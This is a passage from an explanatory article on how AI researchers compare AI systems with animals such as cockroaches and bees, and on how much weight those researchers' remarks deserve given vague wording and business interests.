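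Like Rane and colleagues, Mitchell thinks AI researchers too rarely use the controls that are standard in studies of animals and babies. For example, a network that classified photos of skin lesions was more likely to label a lesion malignant if the photo included a ruler, because doctors had more often photographed malignant lesions with one.

She also describes a more radical objection. Some scholars regard language models as cultural technologies, like libraries or the printing press, through which people use what others have learned. On that view, asking whether a language model is cleverer than a cockroach makes no more sense than asking whether a library is. This view is harder to maintain for AI agents, which, unlike libraries, can order stock or dismiss an employee.

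### How much weight the remarks deserve

These remarks come from individuals, mostly in talks and interviews, not from a survey. The speakers used different words, had different systems in mind and rarely said which of an animal's abilities they meant. Sutton's estimates show how imprecise such remarks can be. In 2025 he called language a small veneer on human intelligence, and in 2026 he called it "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". He didn't explain how to measure either amount.

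Two of the speakers are building rivals to current language models. LeCun is executive chairman of AMI Labs (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*), which reportedly raised $1 billion in its first funding round, according to The Next Web. Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning. Both companies benefit if investors think language models lack something essential. But LeCun was already making the cat comparison in 2023, when he worked for Meta, which was developing its own language models. He may well have started his company because he already held this opinion.

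The opinions aren't independent, since Karpathy was replying to Sutton and both spoke to the same interviewer that autumn. None of the speakers studies insects professionally, so they are better placed to judge what AI systems lack than what a cockroach can do.

A survey could avoid some of these problems by asking about a named animal and a single ability. It could ask, for instance, whether any existing robot can find its way home across a kilometre of countryside, without outside help, as reliably as a honeybee. It should put the question to both biologists who study bees and people who build robots.
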